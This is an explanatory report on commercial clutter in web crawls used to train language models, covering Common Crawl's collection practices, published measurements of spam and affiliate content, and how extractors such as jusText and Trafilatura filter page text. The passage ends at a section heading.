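# Commercial clutter in web training data and its effect on what language models learn

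## What commercial clutter is and how it gets into training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mostly from text that other programs have copied from the web. A web page usually contains more than what a visitor came to read. An article may share the page with a product recommendation, a list of other headlines, a newsletter form and a copyright line. Many pages have no article at all, only text assembled to rank in a search engine. Commercial clutter is the material that a program or template produces to sell something or draw clicks, whether it accompanies an article or fills the whole page.

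People often conflate three claims about clutter: that it is present in training data, that it lowers a model's general ability, and that it skews the model's associations. An association is a measurable tendency to produce or favour one thing when another comes up, such as naming a brand of capsule when asked about insomnia. Clutter could be widespread in the data and do no damage. It could also skew answers on a few subjects without lowering general ability, and even a small skew can hurt someone if the subject is health, drugs, gambling or debt.

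### Kinds of clutter

Affiliate blocks are passages or boxes that recommend a product and link to it with a code that earns the site a commission if the reader buys. Recommendation blocks are lists of further articles, products or sponsored links that software picks, usually under a heading like "you may also like". Templated spam is fixed text with names and keywords filled in. For example, a spammer can turn one paragraph about finding the best locksmith in a given town into nine thousand pages by inserting the names of nine thousand towns.

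Engineers who prepare training data more often talk about boilerplate, which means everything on a page other than its main content, such as menus, footers, notices and advertisements. Boilerplate only partly overlaps with commercial clutter. A privacy notice, for example, is boilerplate but doesn't sell anything. The locksmith page is entirely clutter, but it isn't boilerplate because the spam is its main content. A program that removed boilerplate perfectly would therefore take the affiliate box off a news article but leave the locksmith page intact.

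Text can sell something without being clutter. A model can learn facts about a particular thing from a manufacturer's description of its own pump, a clinic's price list, or a mattress review by someone who slept on it for six months. A rough test is to swap the product or place name for another and see what else would have to change, which on the locksmith page is nothing. Shop catalogues are harder to classify because their pages also come out of a database, but the dimensions and voltages they list are real. Any figure for the share of clutter on the web therefore depends a good deal on how the person counting defined clutter.

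### An invented page and the crawler that collects it

In this invented example, a health site carries "Opioid withdrawal: what to expect, day by day", an accurate 900-word article by a nurse. A box after the third paragraph, headed "Our pick for restless nights", recommends a magnesium and herb capsule and links to a shop that pays the site a commission. A section below the article, headed "You may also like", lists four headlines from the same site, including one about a detox tea, and three sponsored links from an outside advertising network, including one for an online casino. The footer has a copyright line, a privacy link and a notice that the site may earn money from its links.

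When a request for the page arrives, the site's server assembles the HTML, the marked-up text file that describes a web page. It takes the article from a database and inserts the box with the capsule, which nobody picked for this article because the template puts it on every page tagged "sleep" or "addiction". It then adds the four house headlines and the footer. For the sponsored links, the server writes only a script, a small JavaScript program, and the links appear once the visitor's browser has run it.

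A web crawl is a stored copy of many pages that a program has collected. The largest public crawl comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit with about 18 staff, whose crawler is called CCBot. Common Crawl gives the data away and adds a new instalment roughly every month. The October 2026 instalment contains 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*. Common Crawl's *About* page cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of the crawl. The same page puts the crawl's share of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, at more than 80%. Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, a trade press article, puts the share at roughly 60% by training weight, which accounts for how heavily OpenAI drew on each source. According to the article,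 the leading laboratories stopped disclosing their mixes around 2023, so nobody outside them can give the equivalent figure for a current model.

CCBot may never visit the invented page. It skips pages disallowed by a site's robots.txt file, a list of instructions to crawlers, and visits only a sample of the rest. It limits how many addresses it takes from each domain, and the limit depends on how central the domain is in the web's network of links. In 2022, the limit ranged from 1,000 addresses for a domain at the bottom to as many as 35 million for one at the top, according to *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by the project's crawl engineer (Nagel, 2023).

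CCBot doesn't exclude pages for being commercial. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) explains that Common Crawl deliberately curates as little as possible so that its data can serve many kinds of research. For example, it leaves in hate speech for people who study it. It also tolerates some spam, and Nagel's slides state that "it's ok if some is contained in the data". The engineers do intervene when spam uses too many resources. In October 2017, the crawler fetched 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, from a cluster of interlinked spam sites. Common Crawl now limits how many subdomains it crawls per domain and tries to block the worst clusters.

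According to Search Engine Journal, the marketing firm BuzzStream found that 75% of top US and UK news publishers block AI training crawlers. Someone who runs nine thousand locksmith pages has little reason to block them, so opt-outs probably further increase the share of clutter in the data that remains.

### Which blocks the crawler can see

Common Crawl stores the server's reply in a format called WARC, which holds the HTML and the technical headers sent with it. This record is complete enough that Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez, both on Common Crawl's staff, could audit the text and background colours of hundreds of prominent homepages from the archive alone (*Colour Contrast on the Web*, 2026).

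Blocks that only a script can produce will be in the crawl only if CCBot runs the scripts on a page. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the crawler but does not mention scripts. Shawn (2019), in *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc*, asked on the public mailing list how the project differs from the Internet Archive. Nagel, a member of Common Crawl's staff, answered that it keeps only the HTML, without the images, JavaScript and stylesheets that determine how a page looks. Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, asked about paywalls. Greg Lindahl, now the foundation's chief technology officer, replied that some paywalls work only if the visitor's browser executes JavaScript, and that CCBot would not detect them. His reply indirectly implies that CCBot does not run scripts, and Search Engine Journal says outright that it never runs JavaScript.

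The statements conflict on whether the archive includes stylesheets, which control a page's appearance. Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) says that it includes linked ones. This hardly matters for clutter, since stylesheets contain almost no prose. Words that a stylesheet hides from human visitors are still in the HTML, so the archive includes them.

For the invented page the result looks like this:

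| Part of the page | Kind of text | How it gets there | In Common Crawl's stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | main content | server, from the database | yes |
| Capsule box | affiliate block | server, from a template | yes |
| Four house headlines | recommendation block | server, chosen automatically | yes |
| Three sponsored links | recommendation block | script in the visitor's browser | the script, without the links |
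| Footer | boilerplate | server, same on every page | yes |

So the casino link stays out and the capsule gets in. If another site's server wrote the sponsored links and a script added the capsule, the reverse would happen. The outcome depends on the site's software, regardless of how harmful the block is.

The way CCBot requests pages also affects what it receives. It sends no cookies, the small files by which sites recognise returning visitors, so a recommendation system has no browsing history for it and shows it what any unknown visitor would see. It also connects from a data centre in Virginia and asks for pages in English first, which Nagel's slides give as a reason why English may be overrepresented. If a site tailors its offers by country, CCBot presumably receives the American ones. Many sites mark their paid links "nofollow", so CCBot doesn't follow them to the shop, but it still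 collects the text of the box they appear in. The list under the nurse's article may well be different at the crawler's next visit, even though the article will be the same.

All this applies to Common Crawl. OpenAI and other companies also run their own crawlers, and a crawler that opened pages in a full browser would collect the casino link too.

### From stored page to trained model

Text makes up only a small part of a typical web page's HTML. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's WARC files, which include the HTML, came to 84.78 TiB compressed, while the WET files, which hold only the plain text of the same pages, came to 5.84 TiB, about 7% as much. Most of the difference is markup, scripts and styling. Anyone who trains on web text has to extract it from the HTML, and the WET files are the ready-made way to get it. According to Nagel's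 slides, however, Common Crawl doesn't remove navigation, headers or footers from these files, so in the WET version of the invented page, the capsule pitch follows the third paragraph as though it were the fourth.

Developers rarely train on the raw crawl. They usually start from a cleaned version, such as Google's C4 or Hugging Face's FineWeb. To produce one, an extractor converts the HTML to plain text and is meant to keep only the main content. Quality filters, which may be fixed rules or trained classifiers, select which pages or lines to keep. Deduplication removes exact and near copies. Baack considers the filtering behind the popular versions simplistic because much of it targets pornography or boilerplate, such as menu items, and leaves many other kinds of problematic text in place.

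Suppose the extractor removes the footer and the headlines from the invented page but keeps the capsule box, because the box sits between two paragraphs of the article and has the same form as they do. A filter then scores the page as a whole and passes it, box included, because it contains nine hundred words of fluent medical prose.

What remains goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, computes a penalty of −log p, and adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. If the model gave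 the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69. If it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6 and the push is stronger. Over a text of N tokens, the quantity that training tries to bring down is the average

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the token at position i and the expression after the bar is everything that preceded it.

That sum treats the nurse's sentences and the sales pitch the same way. When the text runs on from the third paragraph into "Our pick for restless nights", the penalty is lower if the model gives the capsule's name a higher probability, so training pushes the model to predict that name after a description of opioid withdrawal. One such push among trillions may have no lasting effect. The concern is product boxes that appear beside the same subject on thousands of sites.

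Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train it further, partly on human ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. A finished assistant can also encounter clutter when it searches the web to answer a question, which Common Crawl calls real-time retrieval. That text informs the answer but does not change what the model has learned.

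### Spam on hijacked sites

The capsule box appears with an article that attracts visitors, but templated spam has to attract them by ranking well in search engines. A new domain has no reputation to help it rank, so some spammers take over domains that already have one.

*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) documents an easy way to publish pages under a company's web address without cracking a password. A company rents space for a temporary site from a cloud provider, under a name it chooses freely, and points one of its own subdomains there. If it later gives up the space but forgets to delete the pointer, anyone can register the same name with the provider, and whatever they upload appears under the company's address.

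For three years, the researchers monitored cloud-hosted addresses of companies, governments, universities and popular sites, comparing successive snapshots for suspicious changes. The list grew from 1.5 million to 3.1 million addresses. They found 20,904 hijacks, affecting 31% of the Fortune 500, and more than a third of the hijacks lasted over 65 days. They estimated that about 75% of the HTML samples they collected from the hijacked sites contained search-engine spam, based on reading 100 pages by hand and matching the others by keyword. Using sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers, they counted about 492 million uploaded files, an average of 31,810 per site.

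Most of the keywords related to gambling and pornography. The most common term in the pages' keyword tags was "slot", followed by "online" and "judi", Indonesian for gambling. About 62% of the search spam used doorway pages, which are low-quality pages built to rank for a search term and send visitors to a site that pays for the traffic. Many of these pages contained text about gambling taken from Wikipedia, which makes them harder to recognise as spam by the quality of their writing.

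Some of the spam was invisible to ordinary visitors. Showing crawlers something different from what people see is called cloaking, and about 1% of the sites used a form of it that the researchers could identify, serving masses of machine-generated Japanese pages only to crawlers. That figure doesn't include other forms of cloaking. On hundreds of hijacked domains, the front page showed a maintenance notice while thousands of other pages lay behind it, so a person who typed in the address might well not have noticed the spam.

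Frieß and colleagues studied live sites, so their figures don't directly measure how many of these pages Common Crawl fetched or how many ended up in a training set. The crawler's rules make some uptake likely, though. CCBot reads any sitemap listed in a site's robots.txt file, and on the cloaked sites the attackers had altered that file to steer crawlers towards the spam. Common Crawl's page limits probably also increase uptake from hijacked subdomains. Under the 2022 limits in Nagel's slides, a spam site of 31,810 pages on an unknown domain would have had at most 800 of them crawled per host, whereas a host under a top-ranked domain could have up to 150,000. A hijacked subdomain of a well-linked company would get the company's limit.

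Cloaking could keep spam out of the archive or add to it. CCBot identifies itself with every request, so a site that shows spam only to Google's crawler can send CCBot the ordinary page. A site that serves spam to every crawler will put text into the archive that no human visitor has seen.

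## How much of the crawled web and of training sets is commercial clutter

Besides spam on hijacked websites, researchers have counted page templates, affiliate links, product pages, promotional tone and machine-written text. All overlap with commercial clutter, but none matches it exactly.

The measured share of clutter depends as much on the unit of counting as on the definition. Suppose a crawl holds 90 articles of 900 words each and 10 shop pages of 200 words each, and five of the articles also contain a 60-word affiliate box. Shop pages then make up 10% of the pages but only 2.4% of the words. Pages with an affiliate box make up 5% of the pages, but the boxes themselves make up only 0.4% of the words. The 10% and the 0.4% can't meaningfully be added, because one is a share of pages and the other is a share of words.

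A share also depends on the language, on who or what applied the labels, and on whether the text had already been through filters.

### Templates and affiliate links on the raw web

David Gibson, Kunal Punera and Andrew Tomkins estimated in *The Volume and Evolution of Web Page Templates* (2005) that material repeated across several pages, mostly for layout, navigation and branding, made up 40 to 50% of the content on the web. That share had doubled in eight years and was still growing by 6 to 8% a year.

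This measurement is more than twenty years old and mainly captures boilerplate. A test for repetition doesn't distinguish menus from advertisements. It would count the capsule box from the invented health site and nearly all of a templated locksmith page, but it would miss part of a recommendation block whose headlines change from page to page.

Affiliate links are easier to identify, because their addresses usually follow a pattern set by the network that pays the commission. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, used these patterns to compare search results with the wider web. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils", taking the product categories from two public lists. Between August 2022 and September 2023 they repeatedly collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results.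 They then checked every link in each page's HTML against the patterns of nine affiliate networks, including Amazon's and eBay's, and counted a page as having affiliate links if at least one link matched.

Bevendorff and colleagues used ClueWeb22-B, a research collection of 200 million popular web pages, as their baseline. They tested 79 million of its English pages for affiliate links and found them on 2.35%. They also ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks the collection's pages by a simple word-matching formula. Affiliate links appeared on 18% of ChatNoir's results, compared with 29% for Startpage, 41% for DuckDuckGo and 42% for Bing. None of these shares reaches half, although the researchers write in their abstract that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing.

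The 2.35% probably understates how many of the baseline pages earn commissions. The test misses networks outside the nine, links that a script adds in the browser, and paid links that a site disguises behind its own address. It would miss the capsule on the health site, for example, if the shop ran its own commission scheme. But the test also counts a long history of the bicycle with one paid link to a book the same as a page consisting only of product boxes. Pages with only product boxes seem to be rare in the collection, since only about 0.1% of the ClueWeb22 pages had 40 or more affiliate links, compared with about 5% of Startpage's results and 10% of Bing's and DuckDuckGo's.

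The baseline also differs from a training crawl because ClueWeb22-B consists of popular pages, whereas Common Crawl includes at least some pages from very obscure domains. Affiliate links could be rarer or more common on those domains. Spam can take up a visible part of a raw crawl, as the October 2017 cluster did.

Repeating the link test on a finished training set requires going back to the HTML, because extraction usually strips out the link addresses and leaves only the sales text.

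### Why search results hold more affiliate pages than a crawl

Most of the gap between 2.35% and 42% comes from the choice of queries. Someone who searches for the "best" anvil is asking for a product review, and reviews are where affiliate links earn money. Bevendorff and colleagues used keywords in headings to estimate the share of pages that were reviews. It was 7% in ClueWeb22, 39% in ChatNoir's results, 54% in Startpage's and 59% in Bing's and DuckDuckGo's. The keyword test is rough (79% accurate on 200 pages that two of the researchers labelled by hand), but the differences between sources are large.

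ChatNoir searches the same collection the baseline was drawn from, so the rise from 2.35% to 18%, nearly eightfold, comes from selecting pages that match a product query. The share in the commercial engines' results is higher still, at 29% to 42%, or 1.6 to 2.3 times ChatNoir's. Search-engine optimisation probably explains part of this difference, since site owners tune their pages for Google and Bing, not for a research tool like ChatNoir. But the commercial engines also search a larger and newer web, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to optimisation.

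Across all the Startpage and Bing results, the average number of affiliate links per page also fell almost in a straight line from the first result to the last (a correlation of −0.99), although the number of links on a single page predicted its rank poorly. Bevendorff and colleagues sorted the most frequent sites by hand and classed 9% of Startpage's as spam, 23% of Bing's and 31% of DuckDuckGo's, but only 3% of ChatNoir's.

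CCBot collects pages without a search query, so it gathers product reviews and library opening hours alike. The shares of commercial clutter found in search results therefore don't carry over to pretraining data. They are more relevant to a finished assistant that searches the web when someone asks what to buy.

### Selling pages in a filtered English set

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured the make-up of text much closer to what a model trains on. They started with 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept about 200 billion (12%) after applying fixed filtering rules and removing duplicates. They then used Meta's language model Llama-3.1-405B to sort 100,000 web pages into 24 formats and, separately, 24 topics. They used most of those labels to train a much smaller classifier, which labelled the whole 200-billion-token set. They call the system WebOrganizer.

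Personal blogs were the largest format, with 22.9% of the tokens, followed by product pages with 11.5%. Pages consisting mainly of spam or advertisements made up 2.2%. Listicles (articles in list form, such as a "top 10") made up 3.1% and user reviews 1.9%, and both often serve to sell things. Each page has exactly one format, so the shares can be added. Product pages and spam together make up 13.7%, and listicles and user reviews bring the total to 18.7%.

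Much of that total is not clutter. WebOrganizer's product pages include a manufacturer's description of its pump and a university's description of a course. A listicle may recommend four places to visit without earning its publisher anything. The total also leaves out some clutter, such as product catalogues, which fall under "content listings", a category with another 7.9% of the tokens.

None of these formats captures affiliate blocks inside articles. Each page is labelled by its most prominent format, so the nurse's piece on opioid withdrawal, including the capsule pitch, would probably be labelled a knowledge article. The classifier also processes one page at a time, so it can't detect that a locksmith page is one of 9,000 similar pages, and it may well label the page an ordinary product page if the text is fluent.

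The small classifier chose the same format as Llama on 91.8% of the test pages where Llama was at least 75% confident. Llama was that confident on 79% of the pages. For the worst format, agreement was 80.5%. Errors matter most for small categories. For example, if the classifier mislabeled 1% of non-spam tokens as spam, those tokens would make up nearly half of the 2.2% labeled spam.

Wettig and colleagues also looked for the mixture of formats that would produce the best model. They trained 512 small models, each on a billion tokens with a different random mixture, and tested them on MMLU, which consists of exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the score from the mixture and searched for the mixture with the best predicted score, limiting each format to 6.5 times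 its original share.

They compared these mixtures with what two widely used quality filters keep. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, while DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The table gives percentages of tokens.

| Format | Filtered set | Best mixture for MMLU | For HellaSwag | For both | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
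|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Listicles | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| All four | 18.7 | 8.0 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

All three optimised mixtures reduce the share of product pages, and two of them leave out spam altogether. Those two also leave out user reviews, which often contain real experience, so the omission of spam doesn't prove that spam does damage. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so when the MMLU mixture raises academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8%, other formats must shrink whether or not they do any harm.

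Some of the weights look like noise. The mixture for both tests nearly doubles the share of listicles, even though the mixture for each test alone reduces it. Wettig and colleagues warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise because they are based on relatively few runs of small models. Neither test measures which brands a model recommends, so the weights are not evidence about skewed associations.

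The two quality filters cut product pages and spam from 13.7% to between 4% and 5%. FineWeb-Edu reduces spam to about a fifth of its former share. DCLM-fasttext removes more of the product pages but reduces spam only to about 60% of its former share, perhaps because some spam has the helpful, explanatory tone that the filter scores highly.

The overall share gives only a rough estimate for sensitive subjects. Health pages make up 6.5% of the tokens in the filtered set. Topic and format were nearly independent overall, with a normalised mutual information of 0.10, where 0 means no relation. If they were fully independent for health pages, product pages and spam about health would make up 0.9% of the set, or about 1.8 billion tokens. The true figure could be well above or below that, since some pairs of topic and format may be more closely related than the average. Gambling is even harder to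 estimate because WebOrganizer groups it with video games and board games. FineWeb-Edu more than doubles the share of health text, to 14.3%, so any clutter that survives on health pages gains weight in the training set.

Labelling individual lines instead of whole pages can catch a sales pitch inside an article. Researchers who did this for FineWeb classed 2.23% of the lines as promotional or spam.

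### Promotional tone across corpora and languages

WebOrganizer's labels describe a page's format but not how promotional it is. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small language models that label documents for 18 properties, two of which are relevant to clutter. "Commercial bias" has five levels, which are none, minimal, moderate, heavy and pure marketing. "Content ratio" estimates how much of a document is meaningful content rather than navigation, advertisements and interface text, using five bands from 90–100% down to 0–9%.

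A page's content ratio doesn't always reflect how commercial it is. A page of menus has a low content ratio even if it sells nothing, and the locksmith page could have a high one and still be pure marketing. The nurse's article would probably have a high content ratio and minimal or moderate commercial bias. The commercial bias scale can therefore reflect an affiliate box that WebOrganizer's format label doesn't capture, but it doesn't measure how much of the text the box takes up.

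Idahl and colleagues used their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, to label about three billion documents from web crawls, PDFs, Wikipedia and other sources. OpenEuroLLM, a European project that hosts the labels, now lists 5.89 billion rows. One of the labels is business sector, which has 37 possible values, including gambling and healthcare. Anyone can therefore count the heavily commercial documents about gambling or health in these collections, and those counts are more relevant to the question of harm than a web-wide average.

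Idahl and colleagues compared German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. Although all six had gone through the same processing, commercial bias and information density varied more between languages than any other property compared. Educational value and signs of reasoning were more uniform. The researchers think the differences probably reflect what is on the web in each language, but part of the variation could also come from the labelling, since they note that language models judge text less reliably in some languages than in others. Either way, an English figure such as 11.5% for product pages is a poor guide to Finnish. Researchers have separately measured how much of the Chinese text in mC4, the multilingual version of C4, is polluted.

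Idahl and colleagues also checked Nemotron-CC, an English training set from Nvidia that sorts Common Crawl pages into five quality tiers. They labelled 10,000 documents from each tier. Documents in the higher tiers were better written and more informative on average, but even the top tier included some with heavy commercial bias and some that were pure marketing. A single quality score can miss commercial content because an advertisement may be fluent, well organised and full of detail.

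Text quality also varies by source within a single language. Idahl and colleagues rated 21.4% of the German documents in FinePDFs, a collection of text from PDF files, as excellent in quality, compared with 2.4% in FineWeb-2. These ratings measure writing and substance, not commercial content, but they show that one collection's average can differ greatly from another's.

Pooling the collections can also give misleading totals. Hartel and Dürr, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha, list six public German datasets or German parts of datasets totaling 1.94 trillion tokens. They call this an upper bound because HPLT, FineWeb-2 and German Commons all derive from Common Crawl and overlap considerably. A marketing page in both HPLT and FineWeb-2 would count twice. About another 600 billion tokens are machine translations of English datasets, so German text can also contain sales pitches from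 English pages.

There is no human benchmark for the propella-1 labels. On 3,000 test documents, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.779 for agreement with Google's Gemini-3-Pro, averaged over 17 properties, where 1 means complete agreement. The frontier models that supplied the training labels may share Gemini's errors. If all of them mislabeled polished marketing as information, the mistake wouldn't lower the agreement score. Idahl and colleagues had not yet tested whether filtering by these labels produces a better model.

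### The growth of machine-written pages

Most of these measurements use web pages from before language models were writing much of the web. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) tracks that change in Common Crawl. Pew took a random sample of 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. It scored each page with an open detector from Pangram, on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written). Pew counted any page with a score of at least 0.2 as showing meaningful signs of AI writing or editing.

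The detector flagged around 1% of pages from before the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which Pew Research Center attributes largely to false alarms. It flagged 35% of pages in the July 2026 crawl with a publication date after that release.

The 35% applies to recent, dated pages, not the whole crawl, which includes much older text. Only 10 to 15% of the pages in each sample had a detectable date, so the estimate rests on at most about 1,500 pages, which aren't a random subset of the web. Dolezal and colleagues (2026) also found 35% for newly published websites, using Internet Archive data. Pew also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 62,370 pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of them, but most pages were human-written, which makes high agreement easy to reach. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

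Pew's figures don't show how much machine-written and commercial pages overlap. If the nurse asked a chatbot to tidy up her article, the page could pass the 0.2 threshold without selling anything, and spammers can fill in templates without a language model.

Machine-written text could make clutter harder to count. Repetition reveals templated spam, but a language model can word each of the nine thousand locksmith pages differently. Bevendorff and colleagues found that harmless content and spam were already becoming harder to tell apart, and they expected generative AI to make this worse.

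### The figures side by side

| Source | What the figure covers | Unit | Stage and language | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | template material, mostly not commercial | page content | raw web, 2005 | repetition across pages | 40–50% |
| Common Crawl | one spam cluster | pages | raw crawl, October 2017, all languages | engineers' investigation | 1.5% |
| Bevendorff and colleagues | at least one affiliate link | pages | popular web pages, English | link patterns | 2.35% |
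| Bevendorff and colleagues | at least one affiliate link | search results | product queries, mostly English | link patterns | 18–42% |
| Wettig and colleagues | mainly spam or ads | tokens | filtered crawl, English | classifier trained on Llama's labels | 2.2% |
| Wettig and colleagues | product pages | tokens | filtered crawl, English | classifier trained on Llama's labels | 11.5% |
| Line labels for FineWeb | promotion or spam | lines | filtered crawl, English | line-by-line labelling | 2.23% |
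| Pew Research Center | signs of AI writing, commercial or not | pages dated after ChatGPT's release | raw crawl, July 2026, English | AI detector | 35% |

The three values near 2% agree only by coincidence, because they count pages with a paid link, tokens on spam pages and promotional lines.

The best-supported estimates cover whole pages in filtered English text. Clutter makes up about 2% of the tokens if only WebOrganizer's spam category counts, 14% if every product page also counts, and 19% if listicles and user reviews do too. The two higher totals include much useful text. Applying either of the two stricter quality filters lowers these shares to roughly 0.5 to 1.4%, 4 to 5% and 8 to 9%. None of these figures measures affiliate and recommendation blocks inside articles, which would add to the totals. The raw crawl probably contains more clutter than the filtered text, but there is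 no comparable token count for it.

Even a small share can be a lot of text. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb, 2.2% would be 330 billion tokens, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

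## How extractors separate an article from the blocks around it

HTML doesn't reliably mark where an article ends and an advertisement begins. The standard includes tags such as "article" and "aside", but websites use them inconsistently and often put advertisements in the middle of the main text, as Liu, Peng and colleagues point out in *Dripper* (2025). An extractor has to infer what each part of a page is from other evidence, such as its length, links, wording or the names in the surrounding markup.

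The public training sets use different extractors. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb uses Trafilatura, DCLM uses resiliparse, and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC uses jusText. Google built C4 from Common Crawl's ready-made WET files, which still contain menus and product boxes. The filters then process whatever text the extractor leaves in, usually without the HTML.

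### jusText and link density

jusText came out of Jan Pomikálek's doctoral research at Masaryk University in Brno, which released it in 2011. It was meant for linguists, who wanted large collections of full sentences. The program cuts a page into blocks at the tags that browsers display as separate blocks, such as paragraphs, headings, list items and table cells. For each block it computes the length, the share of stop words (very common words like "the", "of" and "you") and the link density:

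link density = linked words / all words

A menu has a link density close to 1, and a page of a novel has 0. Stop words help because ordinary sentences contain many of them, while menus and strings of keywords contain few. According to the change log in PyPI's *Heuristic based boilerplate removal tool*, jusText has counted characters instead of words where possible since August 2011, so that it also works for languages such as Chinese and Thai.

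Each block gets a first label from these rules:

1. A block with a link density above 0.2 is "bad".
2. A block of fewer than 70 characters is "bad" if it contains a link and "short" if it doesn't.
3. A longer block is "bad" if stop words make up less than 30% of its words.
4. Any other block is "good" if it has more than 200 characters and at least 32% stop words, and "near-good" if it doesn't.

The thresholds are the defaults in *justext 0.2.0*, the docs.rs guide to a Rust version of the program. NVIDIA's documentation for its data-preparation software lists the same values on the page *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*.

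jusText treats the labels "good" and "bad" as final and classifies the remaining blocks by looking at their neighbours, assuming that article text and boilerplate each tend to come in clusters. It keeps a near-good block unless the nearest block labelled good or bad is bad on both sides. It keeps a short block if both of those neighbours are good, and usually drops it if they differ. It keeps a short heading if a good block follows within 200 characters.

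A recommendation block might consist of the words "You may also like" and four linked headlines of nine words each. Since 36 of its 40 words are linked, its link density is 0.9, and jusText drops it. If the site makes each headline a separate list item, each item has a link density of 1, and jusText drops them too.

An affiliate paragraph, such as a pitch for the capsule on the invented health page, might look like this, with the link in italics:

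> When you cannot sleep, something gentle by the bed can help. We like *this magnesium and herb night capsule* because it is easy to take and will not leave you groggy in the morning. Most of our readers take one with water about an hour before bed. You do not need a prescription.

The link covers 6 of the 60 words, a link density of 0.1, or 0.12 by characters. The paragraph has about 300 characters, and more than half of its words are stop words. jusText therefore labels it "good" and keeps it wherever it appears on the page. By word count, the site could link 12 of the 60 words before the paragraph reached the limit. If a "Buy now" button follows, jusText drops it because it is short and linked. The training text then contains the recommendation without the clearest sign that someone is selling something.

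Masaryk University says jusText removes most ungrammatical text, such as advertisements. That description fits banners and lists of offers, but not advertisements written in full sentences. The link rule can also remove real content. For example, jusText drops an encyclopaedia paragraph with links on 15 of its 60 words because its link density is 0.25.

### Trafilatura's rules and fallbacks

Trafilatura relies more on the page's structure. According to its current source code, it first strips unwanted elements and sets aside readers' comments, which it adds back after the article by default. It then looks for the part of the page that holds the main text. docs.rs' *CompiledXpaths*, which documents a Rust version, lists five patterns for likely containers. The program tries them in order and takes the first match. Other patterns identify elements to discard, including navigation, footers,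 advertisements and teasers. Trafilatura's main extraction code also deletes elements based on link density.

These patterns depend on tags and on the names a site's developers gave to parts of the page. A box named "advert" is easy to recognise, but an extractor may well keep the same box if it is named "editors-choice", because the paragraph inside has too few links to stand out.

Unless the user asks for a fast mode, Trafilatura next compares its result with that of readability, an algorithm developed for the simplified reading view in browsers. It switches to readability's text if its own result is empty or if readability's is more than twice as long. It can also switch if its own result has no paragraph text or more tables than paragraphs.

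After that, Trafilatura tries jusText if the extracted text is very short or still contains leftovers such as a sidebar, a button or a footer. If there are leftovers, it can accept jusText's version even if it is only a third as long. If the text is merely short, it can accept jusText's version only if it is longer. If there is still too little text, Trafilatura runs a cruder extraction on the uncleaned page.

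When Trafilatura calls jusText, it loosens all five of the main thresholds:

| Threshold | jusText's default | Inside Trafilatura |
|---|---|---|
| Highest link density allowed | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Length below which a block is "short" | 70 characters | 50 characters |
| Length above which a block can be "good" | 200 characters | 150 characters |
| Stop words needed for "good" | 32% | 20% |
| Stop words needed for "near-good" | 30% | 10% |

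Most of these fallbacks protect against losing the article, but they do little to keep clutter out. A length comparison can even favour clutter, because the words in a product box count towards the length. A page with very little text of its own is the most likely to get the crude extraction from the uncleaned HTML.

Extractors can also keep recommendation blocks, despite their links. rahulbot (2024), writing for Media Cloud, a project that studies online news, reported to Trafilatura's developers that the program kept links to "related" stories at the end of articles on a variety of sites. The report gives examples but no failure rate.

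### Resiliparse's tag rules

Resiliparse does less work per page. Li and colleagues describe it as a set of simple rules, written in optimised C++, that match tags and text patterns. One such rule might discard every element with "sidebar" in its name. DCLM's developers preferred resiliparse for its speed, which matters when processing billions of pages.

Resiliparse also leaves more text than Trafilatura or jusText. Li and colleagues ran all three extractors on the same Common Crawl pages and applied the same filters and duplicate removal to each output. In their middle-sized test, 193 billion tokens remained with resiliparse, 135 billion with Trafilatura and 124 billion with jusText. Some of the extra text may be clutter, but some is tables and other useful material that jusText drops, and the token counts don't distinguish the two.

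### A small language model that labels blocks

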